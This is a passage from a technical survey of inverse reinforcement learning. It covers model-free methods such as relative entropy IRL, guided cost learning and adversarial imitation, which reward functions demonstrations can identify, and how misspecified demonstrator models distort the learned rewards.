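Importance sampling solves this problem. It estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. The learner runs a policy π and records the trajectories. Let D(τ) be the product of the probabilities of all the chance events along τ, U(τ) the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities, and π(τ) the same product for the policy that the learner ran. The learner produces τ with probability D(τ)π(τ), while P(τ) is proportional to D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)). The weight is therefore

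w(τ) = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / ( D(τ)π(τ) ) = ( U(τ)/π(τ) ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

The unknown D(τ) cancels, and dividing by the sum of the weights also removes Z(θ). The estimate of the model's total is Σ w(τ)fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ), which requires only the recorded features and the action probabilities of two known policies.

Suppose the slow road in the two-route example crosses a railway, and the barrier is down 30% of the time. The learner does not need this figure, because the barrier will be down on about 30% of its own trips along that road. The dynamics still affect the estimate through these sampled trips.

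Suppose there is no railway, and the learner makes 100 trips, choosing between the two routes by tossing a coin, and takes each route 50 times. With a random baseline, a fast trip has a weight of 1 and a slow trip has a weight of e^θ. Ignoring the tolerances, the weighted average delay matches the driver's 0.2 when θ = −1.39, as before. If the coin had given 60 fast trips and 40 slow ones, the answer would be −0.98. The number of sampled trips and the number of demonstrations therefore both limit the accuracy of the reward.

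With a random baseline, the method also shares the flaw of the path model that made people look risk-seeking. P is then that same model, so it still gives the lottery a probability of 56% when the sure reward is better. Removing the need for transition probabilities does not correct how the method handles chance.

### The racetrack, the gridworld and the ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where attempts to accelerate or brake succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The learner had 10 demonstrations and three features, one for crossing the finish line, one for leaving the track and a constant. For comparison, they ran maximum entropy with a model estimated from randomly sampled trajectories. Both methods learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. The model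 was easy to estimate here because the experimenters supplied the list of possible next states, which left only the success probabilities to learn, and because every race began on the same line.

The second test was a 50 by 50 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 or −1 everywhere else. Moves failed 30% of the time, and trajectories started anywhere. With 10 demonstrations again, the method with a learned model missed the reward at the goal, and its policy earned about zero on average. Boularias and colleagues blame the scattered starting points, which made the learned model inaccurate. The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the true one from 10 random trajectories. Ten trajectories of 100 steps cover at most 1,000 of the grid's 10,000 combinations of state and action, so a model built from them would have no data on most combinations.

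In both tests, the experimenters used the true dynamics to compute the final policies so they could compare the rewards fairly. The results show that a learner can find a reward without a model, but a designer would still need a way to find a good policy for that reward.

The third task was a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The demonstrations were ten motion-capture recordings of people succeeding. To test the learned reward, a local search started from seven other recordings, altered slightly so that the ball missed. The search succeeded every time after about 1,000 sampled trajectories, while a version of maximum margin planning that used reinforcement learning in place of a planner needed more trajectories. The reward had 290 features, made up of 29 measurements in each of 10 time windows. One measurement was whether the ball was in the cup, which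 is also how the experimenters defined success, so the designers had already supplied much of the reward that the method was meant to learn.

### Importance weights on long trajectories

A trajectory's weight is a product of one factor per step, so the weights become very uneven as trajectories get longer. Suppose each step offers two actions, the learner samples them with equal probability, and under P the better one has a probability of 0.9. Each step then multiplies the trajectory's normalised weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average of the squared factor is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64, so after H steps the average squared weight is 1.64^H. This is roughly how many sampled trajectories it takes to equal one drawn from P. It is about 140 for 10 steps and about 55 billion for 50. In a typical sample of long trajectories, one or two have nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends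 almost entirely on them.

Researchers who evaluate policies from old data have the same problem, which they call the "curse of horizon" (*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, 2025). Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Boularias and colleagues do, reduces the variance but doesn't remove the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that this kind of estimate can need on the order of 2^H trajectories to reduce its squared error by a constant factor.

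These are worst cases, and the 50 by 50 grid was probably an easy problem despite its 100-step trajectories. A random walk seldom reaches the goal, whereas the demonstrator heads for it, so even a poor estimate shows that the weight on the goal should rise. A task that requires precise control is harder, because random actions almost never produce anything resembling a good trajectory.

### Guided cost learning

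The weights would all be equal if the learner could sample from P itself. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, get closer to this by improving the sampling policy as the cost changes. Writing c(τ) for the total cost of a trajectory and q(τ) for its probability under the sampling policy, they minimise

average cost of the demonstrations + log( average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the samples ).

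The second term estimates log Z. The cost is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, without hand-designed features. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to those from earlier rounds.
2. Adjust the network so that the cost of the demonstrations falls relative to the weighted samples.
3. Improve the controller a little for the new cost, with a bonus for randomness and a limit on how far it can move from the previous controller.

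The controller improves by only one step each time, so there is no full inner loop. Every trajectory the robot makes helps both to improve the controller and to estimate Z.

In step 3, the algorithm uses the recent trajectories to fit a separate linear approximation of the dynamics at each moment of the movement. The designer supplies no model, but the algorithm learns a local one, which may be why Osa and colleagues classified the method inconsistently.

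Such a flexible cost needs several safeguards. If none of the samples resembles the demonstrations, the network can lower the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely without increasing the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened, so they add the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalise costs that change abruptly over time. Without this penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. A second penalty, on costs that rise as a demonstration proceeds, suits tasks that move steadily towards a goal, such as pouring, but would not suit driving laps of a circuit.

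The researchers tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to put a plate gently into a rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. With a cost that the researchers had designed by hand for the plate task, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. The table gives the success rates, which for pouring are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

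| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, controller trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

The relative entropy method used the same network and at least as many samples, but all its samples came from one fixed controller that roughly followed the average demonstration. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from adapting the sampling policy. The pouring results also show that the form of the cost can determine whether a method works.

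The last column matters most to a designer who wants a reward. The learned cost for pouring was good enough to guide the controller trained alongside it, but a new controller trained on the finished cost got only a third of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues explain that costs for complicated movements tend to be valid only near the trajectories sampled during learning, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This is practical for one robot and one task, but it leaves no learned cost to transfer to others.

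### Matching visits with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner who only wants to imitate should bother finding a cost first. They start with maximum causal entropy and allow any cost function c(s,a), subject to a penalty ψ(c):

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_demonstrator[c].

Let ρ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, which was the unknown in Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program. The expected cost of a policy is Σ ρ(s,a)c(s,a), so the two expectations combine into one sum. Ho and Ermon prove that one can also swap the maximum and the minimum, which gives

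minimise over π: −H(π) + max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ],

where ρ_E belongs to the demonstrator. Suppose there is no penalty. If the learner visits any pair of state and action more often than the demonstrator, the maximum can be made infinite by giving that pair an enormous cost. If it visits the pair less often, an enormous negative cost has the same effect. The minimum therefore requires ρ_π = ρ_E everywhere. In other words, finding a cost and then optimising it amounts to matching the demonstrator's visits.

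Exact matching is no use with a few demonstrations, because it would forbid every state and action that they happen not to include. At the other extreme, a penalty that permits only weighted sums of given features, with bounded weights, leads back to the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, which work only if the features are right. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that permits any negative cost and turns the inner maximum into a classification problem:

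max over D of Σ ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)).

D is the discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The best discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). Substituting it into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Generative adversarial networks use the same arrangement for images, with one network producing images and another classifying them as real or generated.

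The algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy, updates the discriminator, and takes one reinforcement learning step with log D as the cost. It observes visits by running the policy, so it doesn't need transition probabilities to compute them. Because the samples come from the current policy, it doesn't need importance weights either.

Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks. In the larger ones, the learner had to move simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A policy trained on the true cost supplied the demonstrations, each about 50 steps long. Some of the average scores are below; higher is better.

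| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | Adversarial imitation | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 3,614 | 51 | 3,572 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | 4,516 | −494 | 734 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 3,187 | 1,612 | −2,053 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 10,201 | 1,397 | 5,093 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4 | −67 | −11 | – |

The advantage was very large on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but absent on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, the adversarial policy scored worse on average than random actions, which score −43. With 11 it roughly equalled behavioural cloning, and with 18 it scored below it again.

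The results for the larger bodies apparently come from one trained policy per setting, so small differences between scores mean little. On a walking task, behavioural cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, which suggests that the scores depended considerably on chance in training.

### Why the discriminator is not a reward

In the two-route example, if the learner starts by taking each route half the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71 for the slow route and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 for the fast one. The slow route has a higher cost, so the learner shifts towards the fast one. If it overshoots and takes the slow route only 10% of the time, the values become 0.33 for the slow route and 0.53 for the fast one, and the slow route now has the lower cost. When the learner matches the driver's 80/20 split, both values are 0.5 and both routes have a cost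 of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the discriminator contains no information about the driver's dislike of delay.

In any task, the discriminator measures the difference between the learner and the demonstrator, so it becomes uninformative when training succeeds. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this as the reason the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, and classes Ho and Ermon's method as imitation only. Saving the discriminator from an earlier stage doesn't help much, because it only describes how to correct the policy at that stage.

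A constant cost can still produce behaviour that looks skilful. A cost of −0.69 is a reward of 0.69 per step, so if an episode ends when the robot falls over, the robot gets more reward by staying upright. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward until the end of the episode is enough for seemingly competent behaviour on Hopper. The cost, log D, is always negative, which may have contributed to the high score on Hopper.

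Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to keep the cost. The learner knows the probability q(τ) with which its own policy produces a trajectory, so this does not have to be learned. They build it into the discriminator, which now estimates the probability that a trajectory is a demonstration:

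D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z.

They proved that training this discriminator, in which only the cost c and the constant Z are learned, is equivalent to guided cost learning. In the two-route example, D still ends at 0.5 for both routes, but this now requires p = q, with both equal to 0.8 for the fast route and 0.2 for the slow one. The costs of the two routes then differ by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, the same weight on delay that maximum entropy finds.

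According to Gleave and Toyer, this version performs poorly in practice, partly because classifying whole trajectories complicates training. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) applied the same idea to single steps. The equivalence depends on the path model, which Gleave and Toyer consider well founded only when the dynamics are deterministic.

### Few demonstrations, many environment samples

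All three methods learned from small numbers of demonstrations, but their use of the environment differed enormously.

| Method and task | Demonstrations | Samples from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, ball in a cup | 10 | about 1,000 trajectories |
| Guided cost learning, plate | at least 20 | 90 trajectories, or 9,000 steps |
| Adversarial imitation, HalfCheetah | 4, or about 200 steps | 25 million steps |
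| Adversarial imitation, Humanoid | 80, or about 4,000 steps | 75 million steps |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, and the figure for relative entropy excludes the later policy search. Still, the PR2 ran at 20 steps a second, so its 9,000 steps took seven and a half minutes of movement. At the same speed, 25 million steps would take about two weeks of continuous movement, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot that can break the plates it handles.

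Ho and Ermon acknowledge that their method does not use environment samples particularly efficiently. It needed about as many as a single run of reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrator from the true cost function, though far fewer than repeating reinforcement learning for every new cost function would require. They attribute the efficiency of guided cost learning to its local models, which work only if linear approximations describe the dynamics well. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) was designed to reduce the number of samples, and later methods such as IQ-Learn avoid adversarial training.

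### Working from logs alone

None of this helps an analyst who has only recordings. Tossou and Dimitrakakis assume that both the reward and the long-run value of each action are weighted sums of features. Consecutive steps in the recordings then give a fixed matrix that converts reward weights into value weights. The learner can use this matrix to find the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable under a softmax rule, without a model, a simulator or an inner loop. In simulated blackjack, their method did better and took much less computing time than the methods they compared it with, all of which knew the dynamics.

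The matrix reflects only what followed the demonstrator's actions. The values of other actions come from the features and can't be checked against the logs. Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried a variant that estimates the action values directly, without inferring a reward, which makes it a form of behavioural cloning. It performed about as well, and slightly better on a gridworld with few demonstrations. Inferring a reward therefore added little in these tests, none of which changed the dynamics.

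*Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) introduced Q-averaging, which estimates action values with a modified form of Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm. The paper tested it on 12 recordings of cars on a real freeway, whose drivers often accelerated as another car merged ahead. Q-averaging fitted the drivers' actions best, followed by Q-softmax, a variant from the same paper. Relative entropy, which used other drivers' trajectories as samples, came third, and a method that relied on a model estimated from the logs came last.

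But a method can fit the recorded actions well and still learn a poor reward. In a small gridworld, the demonstrator avoided blue cells but sometimes slipped onto them. Q-averaging again fitted the actions best, but it gave blue a large positive weight, higher than that of another colour, because it could not tell accidental moves from deliberate ones. The relative entropy method fitted the actions worst, yet it gave blue a negative weight because it could compare the demonstrations with random trajectories that also crossed blue cells.

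## Which parts of a reward demonstrations can reveal, from 2018

An analyst cannot fully determine the reward, even with unlimited demonstrations, the true dynamics and the right behavioural model. The undetermined part causes problems only if the dynamics change.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The potential added on reaching a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies under all dynamics.

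Suppose someone in state S chooses between action a, which has a reward of 1 and leads to X, and action b, which has a reward of 0 and leads to Y. Leaving X or Y has a reward of 0 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. Adding a potential of 5 to Y and 0 to every other state changes the reward for b to 5 and the reward for leaving Y to -5. The total reward is still 1 for choosing a and 0 for choosing b, so no record of this person's behaviour could distinguish the two reward functions.

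A learner might store the shaped reward as one number for each state and action: 1 for a, 5 for b and −5 for leaving Y. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, the true totals are still 1 for a and 0 for b. But under the learned reward, a totals 1 − 5 = −4 and b totals 5, so the learner picks b. This happens because b keeps the 5 that offset the −5 for leaving Y, even though b no longer leads there.

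### What soft-optimal behaviour determines

For soft-optimal demonstrators, who follow the maximum causal entropy model, shaping is the only ambiguity. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning. Take the demonstrator's policy π and any function V of the state. The reward

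r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

makes π soft-optimal, and every reward that explains π has this form. The formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equations, with V as the soft value of each state. Changing V is the same as shaping the reward, averaged over the possible next states.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies 80 independent ones, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining 20, one value of V for each state, stay undetermined however many demonstrations there are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous states and actions, and noted that rewards are also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes. An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals much less, because the policy then gives only inequalities between actions, not the strength of a preference.

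### Separating the reward from the shaping

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Luo and Levine, tries to learn the reward and the shaping as two separate functions. As in generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator compares the demonstrator's steps with the learner's. It has the form

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / ( exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a | s) ),

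where π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned score. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f must equal log π(a | s). This is the reward that the formula above gives when V is zero, so it does explain the behaviour, but Fu and colleagues call it "heavily entangled" with the dynamics. In the two-route example, it gives log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for taking the motorway and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for taking the other road. When roadworks swap the delays, the car stays on the motorway.

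They therefore restrict the score to

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the shaping. The algorithm runs the current policy, trains g and h to distinguish its steps from the demonstrator's, improves the policy using f − log π as the reward, and repeats. The designer then discards h and plans with g in the new environment. If the states record whether the car is in a queue, g can attach the penalty to the queue, wherever it forms.

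g must depend only on the state, because if it could also depend on the action, then for any h there would be a g that gave the same f, and the split between g and h would be arbitrary. Fu and colleagues proved that, with a state-only g, the method recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the environment is "decomposable".

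To see what decomposability requires, suppose two versions of g and h both fit. Let δ(s) be the difference between the two versions of g, and Δ(s) the difference between the two versions of h. For every possible move from s to s′,

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

If s can lead to either x or y, then Δ(x) = Δ(y), and we call x and y linked. If a chain of links connects every pair of states, Δ is the same in every state, and so is δ. The two rewards then differ only by a constant.

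This condition fails for a commuter who must alternate between home and one of two roads. The roads are linked because both can follow home, but home is linked to neither because only home can follow a road. The demonstrations show which road the commuter prefers but not whether the commuter likes being at home, which would matter if a new job allowed working from home. If the commuter could already stay at home on some days, home and both roads could follow home, so all three would be linked and the condition would hold.

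The experiments support the theory, although every environment satisfied the decomposability condition. The simplest experiments used random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions that gave a reward only for actions taken in one state. A state-only learner recovered that reward. In tests where the dynamics changed substantially after learning, state-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When the dynamics stayed the same, the method performed about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, so its advantage was in transfer.

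Kang shows that random transitions can make even a state-only reward ambiguous again. Suppose one action leads to a middle room, and the other leads to a left or right room with equal probability. The demonstrator's choices reveal how the average of the two side rooms compares with the middle one, but not which side room is better. Potentials of −1, 0 and 1 for the left, middle and right rooms average zero under both actions, so the demonstrator's behaviour cannot rule them out. Recovering the reward requires dynamics under which only a constant potential has the same average for every action.

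Random transition tables usually meet this condition. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 48 such equalities for only 16 potentials, which probably explains why the first test succeeded. Real environments have much more structure, and adversarial training does not check whether the condition holds. Kang also notes that the proof assumes training has converged exactly.

### States, actions or transitions

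A reward on states cannot penalize an action itself, such as accelerating, which uses fuel. In the example with a and b, a state-only learner has to attribute the reward of 1 to being in X. After the swap, it picks b because b now leads to X, but the true reward was for taking a. A state-only reward transfers well only if the demonstrator cares about states alone.

A reward on state-action pairs can express such penalties, but demonstrations from a single environment leave an arbitrary potential undetermined for every state. This kind of reward also cannot depend on the next state, so the learner assigns a reward for reaching Y to the action that led there in the demonstrations, even if that action no longer does.

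A reward on transitions, r(s,a,s′), can record this. If the learner assigns a reward of 5 to reaching Y by any action, that reward moves to a when the destinations swap, and the totals are still 1 for a and 0 for b. Shaping is harmless in this form as long as the discount factor stays the same. Fu and colleagues' claim that a reward must depend on the state alone to transfer to all dynamics is therefore too strong for rewards on transitions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that letting the reward depend on the next state reveals structure that analyses of the simpler forms miss.

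The extra detail introduces a different ambiguity, because a demonstrator's choice depends only on the average reward of each action. If braking on a wet road ends in a collision 10% of the time, a reward of −10 for each collision fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of −1 for each use of the brakes. On a dry road where braking ends in a collision only 1% of the time, the first reward gives braking an average of −0.1, while the second still gives it −1. Demonstrations also provide no direct evidence about transitions that never occurred. Before the swap, nobody had seen action a lead to Y, so the learner gets the right answer only if it assumes that reaching Y is worth the same whichever action leads there.

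### Anchors, second environments and simplicity

Economists usually remove the free potentials with an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies its cost. If the anchor a₀ pays zero, the formula for r(s,a) becomes

V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s,a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s).

This gives one equation for each state, with V as the only unknown. When γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and substituting V back gives the reward of every other action.

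In the example with a and b, let the anchors be b and the act of leaving X or Y, so V(X) and V(Y) are both 0. A soft-optimal person takes b with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, so V(S) = −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The reward for a is therefore log 0.73 + 1.31 = 1, which is correct.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any soft-optimal policy can be explained by some reward with a zero anchor. For transfer, though, it matters whether the anchor's true reward is zero. If the true reward were -5 for leaving Y and 5 for b, the calculation would still return 1 for a and 0 for everything else, and the learner would choose wrongly after the swap.

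Another solution is to observe the demonstrator in a second environment. After the swap, a soft-optimal person who follows the true reward still prefers a, by odds of about 2.7 to 1. Under the shaped reward, the odds would be about 8,100 to 1 in favour of b, so a few observations would rule that reward out. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), "sufficiently different" means that no non-trivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way in both.

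*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering a reward shared by two or three demonstrators, including two who differ only in their discount factors. Different discount factors don't help if actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state, because patient and impatient demonstrators then behave identically. Even in the best case, the reward is known only up to an added constant. The constant does no harm if all episodes last equally long, but it can change an agent's behaviour if a new environment allows the agent to end an episode early.

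A designer with only one environment can instead choose the simplest reward that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time. One of its methods finds the reward with the fewest changes by working backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a constant reward can explain the policy. Another looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, by making the table of rewards over time approximately low-rank.

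On a 5 by 5 grid, with a reward that changed five times in 50 steps, the first method found every change when it had the exact policy. From demonstrations, it found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 with one million. Even on a grid this small, it needed eight million trajectories to find all five, far more than any human demonstrator could provide.

Shehab and colleagues tested transfer with the low-rank method, starting from the exact policy on an open grid. They then added walls and measured how well each learned reward predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The low-rank reward had a log-likelihood of −1.252, close to the −1.250 for the true reward. Standard maximum entropy scored −1.324, worse than the −1.285 from keeping the old policy. Standard maximum entropy had the true features, but it was at a disadvantage on this task because it could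 learn only a reward that stayed constant over time.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If a second environment helps, a designer who can change the environment should choose one that reveals parts of the reward that the first did not. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

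They assume a soft-optimal expert and a linear reward with known features. For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly the optimal policy would respond to small changes in the weights. Changes that amount to shaping produce no response, so demonstrations there reveal nothing about them. The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, request demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of the weights is reasonably accurate.
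2. After that, request each demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about combinations of weights that are still uncertain, and update the estimate.

Villin and colleagues proved that the largest loss over the available environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, while the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment outside the set may have an additional loss that no demonstration within the set can reduce.

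The experiments tested the method on training sets of 10 random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. Each run measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The environments differed from one another by similar amounts in some training sets and by uneven amounts in others. The table gives averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
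|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

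When the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, nearly all the benefit came from using several of them, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice helped much more when some environments were nearly redundant. With only one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy, although transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward.

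In a second test, with 100 mazes of 49 cells each, active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally rewarding.

The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, which did slightly worse than the version without one. All the experts were simulated and followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. The test environments were small enough to solve exactly. Computation may be a serious obstacle in larger ones, because each time the learner updates the reward, it has to solve a planning problem in every environment it has used.

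Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it efficiently. They prove that one environment is not enough if trajectories in another can differ in a combination of features that could not vary in the first. The roadworks example is a simple case. Before the roadworks, choosing the motorway always meant one more unit of "motorway" and one less of "delay", so the driver's choices revealed only the difference between the two weights. With roadworks, the motorway adds one unit of each, so the driver's choices reveal the sum of the weights. Together, the two environments determine both weights.

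The same limit applies to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons, where someone says which of two trajectories is better. In one example with five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that many alternatives are no better. With unlimited queries, comparisons did better because they can also rank two bad trajectories, which an optimal demonstrator would never show.

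Larian and colleagues' algorithm lists the inequalities that feedback in each training environment could impose on the reward weights. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, then chooses feedback within the selected environments in the same way. In each run, they generated 50 gridworlds of 36 cells and held out 10 for testing. The reward learned from the algorithm's chosen feedback caused no loss on the held-out grids, but the reward learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, random selection did worse even though it used more environments, 5.2 on average compared with the algorithm's 4.3. These results are close to a best case, because the teacher knew the true reward and made no mistakes.

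### Averaging over all the rewards that fit

When there is no second environment and no credible anchor, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest planning with the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, within some bounds. If the bounds only keep rewards between −1 and 1, and every such reward is equally likely, some policies are more likely than others before the analyst has seen any demonstrations. They instead bound the values and advantages that the rewards produce, which makes all the relevant policies equally likely.

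For a soft-optimal demonstrator, each fitting reward is log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′). Within the bounds, V is positive and negative equally often, so the terms in V average to zero, and the average of these rewards, or centroid, is log π(a | s), up to scale. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

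The analyst can estimate both from recordings, without a dynamics model or an inner loop. If an optimal demonstrator visits 50 states, each in at least 10% of sufficiently long trajectories, about 70 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

But log π is also the reward that Fu and colleagues rejected because it encourages an agent to copy the demonstrator's actions even when the environment has changed. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. On a 10 by 10 grid, they reversed the effect of the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The policies they computed from the centroids mostly repeated the expert's actions instead of steering the agent toward the same places. Copying the actions gives the right answer after the swap in the example with a and b, because the person was rewarded for taking a, but after the roadworks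 it keeps the car in the queue on the motorway.

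## What happens when the assumed demonstrator or dynamics are wrong, from 2018

A driver can take a safe route, which has a reward of 1, or a shortcut, which has a reward of 10 if the road is clear and −10 if it is blocked. The road is clear 40% of the time, so the shortcut's expected reward is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and the driver avoids it. Suppose a learner is given the correct rewards for the safe route and a clear shortcut but assumes that the road is clear 90% of the time. The only unknown is the penalty c for a blocked road. The shortcut is worse than the safe route if 0.9 × 10 − 0.1c < 1, so the learner must infer a penalty above 80, more than eight times the true one.

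If the driver follows the softmax rule and occasionally takes the shortcut, the learner gets a single value for c, but it is no better. The driver values the shortcut 3 units below the safe route, and the learner can reproduce that difference only with c = 110. More demonstrations would reduce the uncertainty around 110 without correcting the error.

This is misspecification, a mismatch between what the method assumes and the truth. It can go unnoticed for a long time, because while the learner plans with the same wrong figure of 90%, its two errors cancel and it avoids the shortcut, as it should. But if the road improves and actually becomes clear 90% of the time, the shortcut becomes worth 8, and a car that puts the penalty for a blocked road at 110 still takes the safe route, losing 7 on every trip. A learner that knows the road perfectly makes the same mistake if the driver misjudges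 it.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

The learner could correct its estimate if it knew what the driver believed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst can infer without any knowledge of this kind. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", the rule that turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The analyst knows the dynamics and the person's whole policy, and wants to split the policy into the reward and the planner.

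When the planner is unknown, every reward fits the observed policy, because the analyst can pair any reward with a planner that ignores it and always returns that policy. Observing the person in a second environment reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it need not reduce this one, because the planner can also differ between environments. Whatever policy the learner adopts, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward.

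The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. For the driver who avoids the shortcut, they would count these explanations among the simplest:

- The driver has no preferences and takes the safe route regardless.
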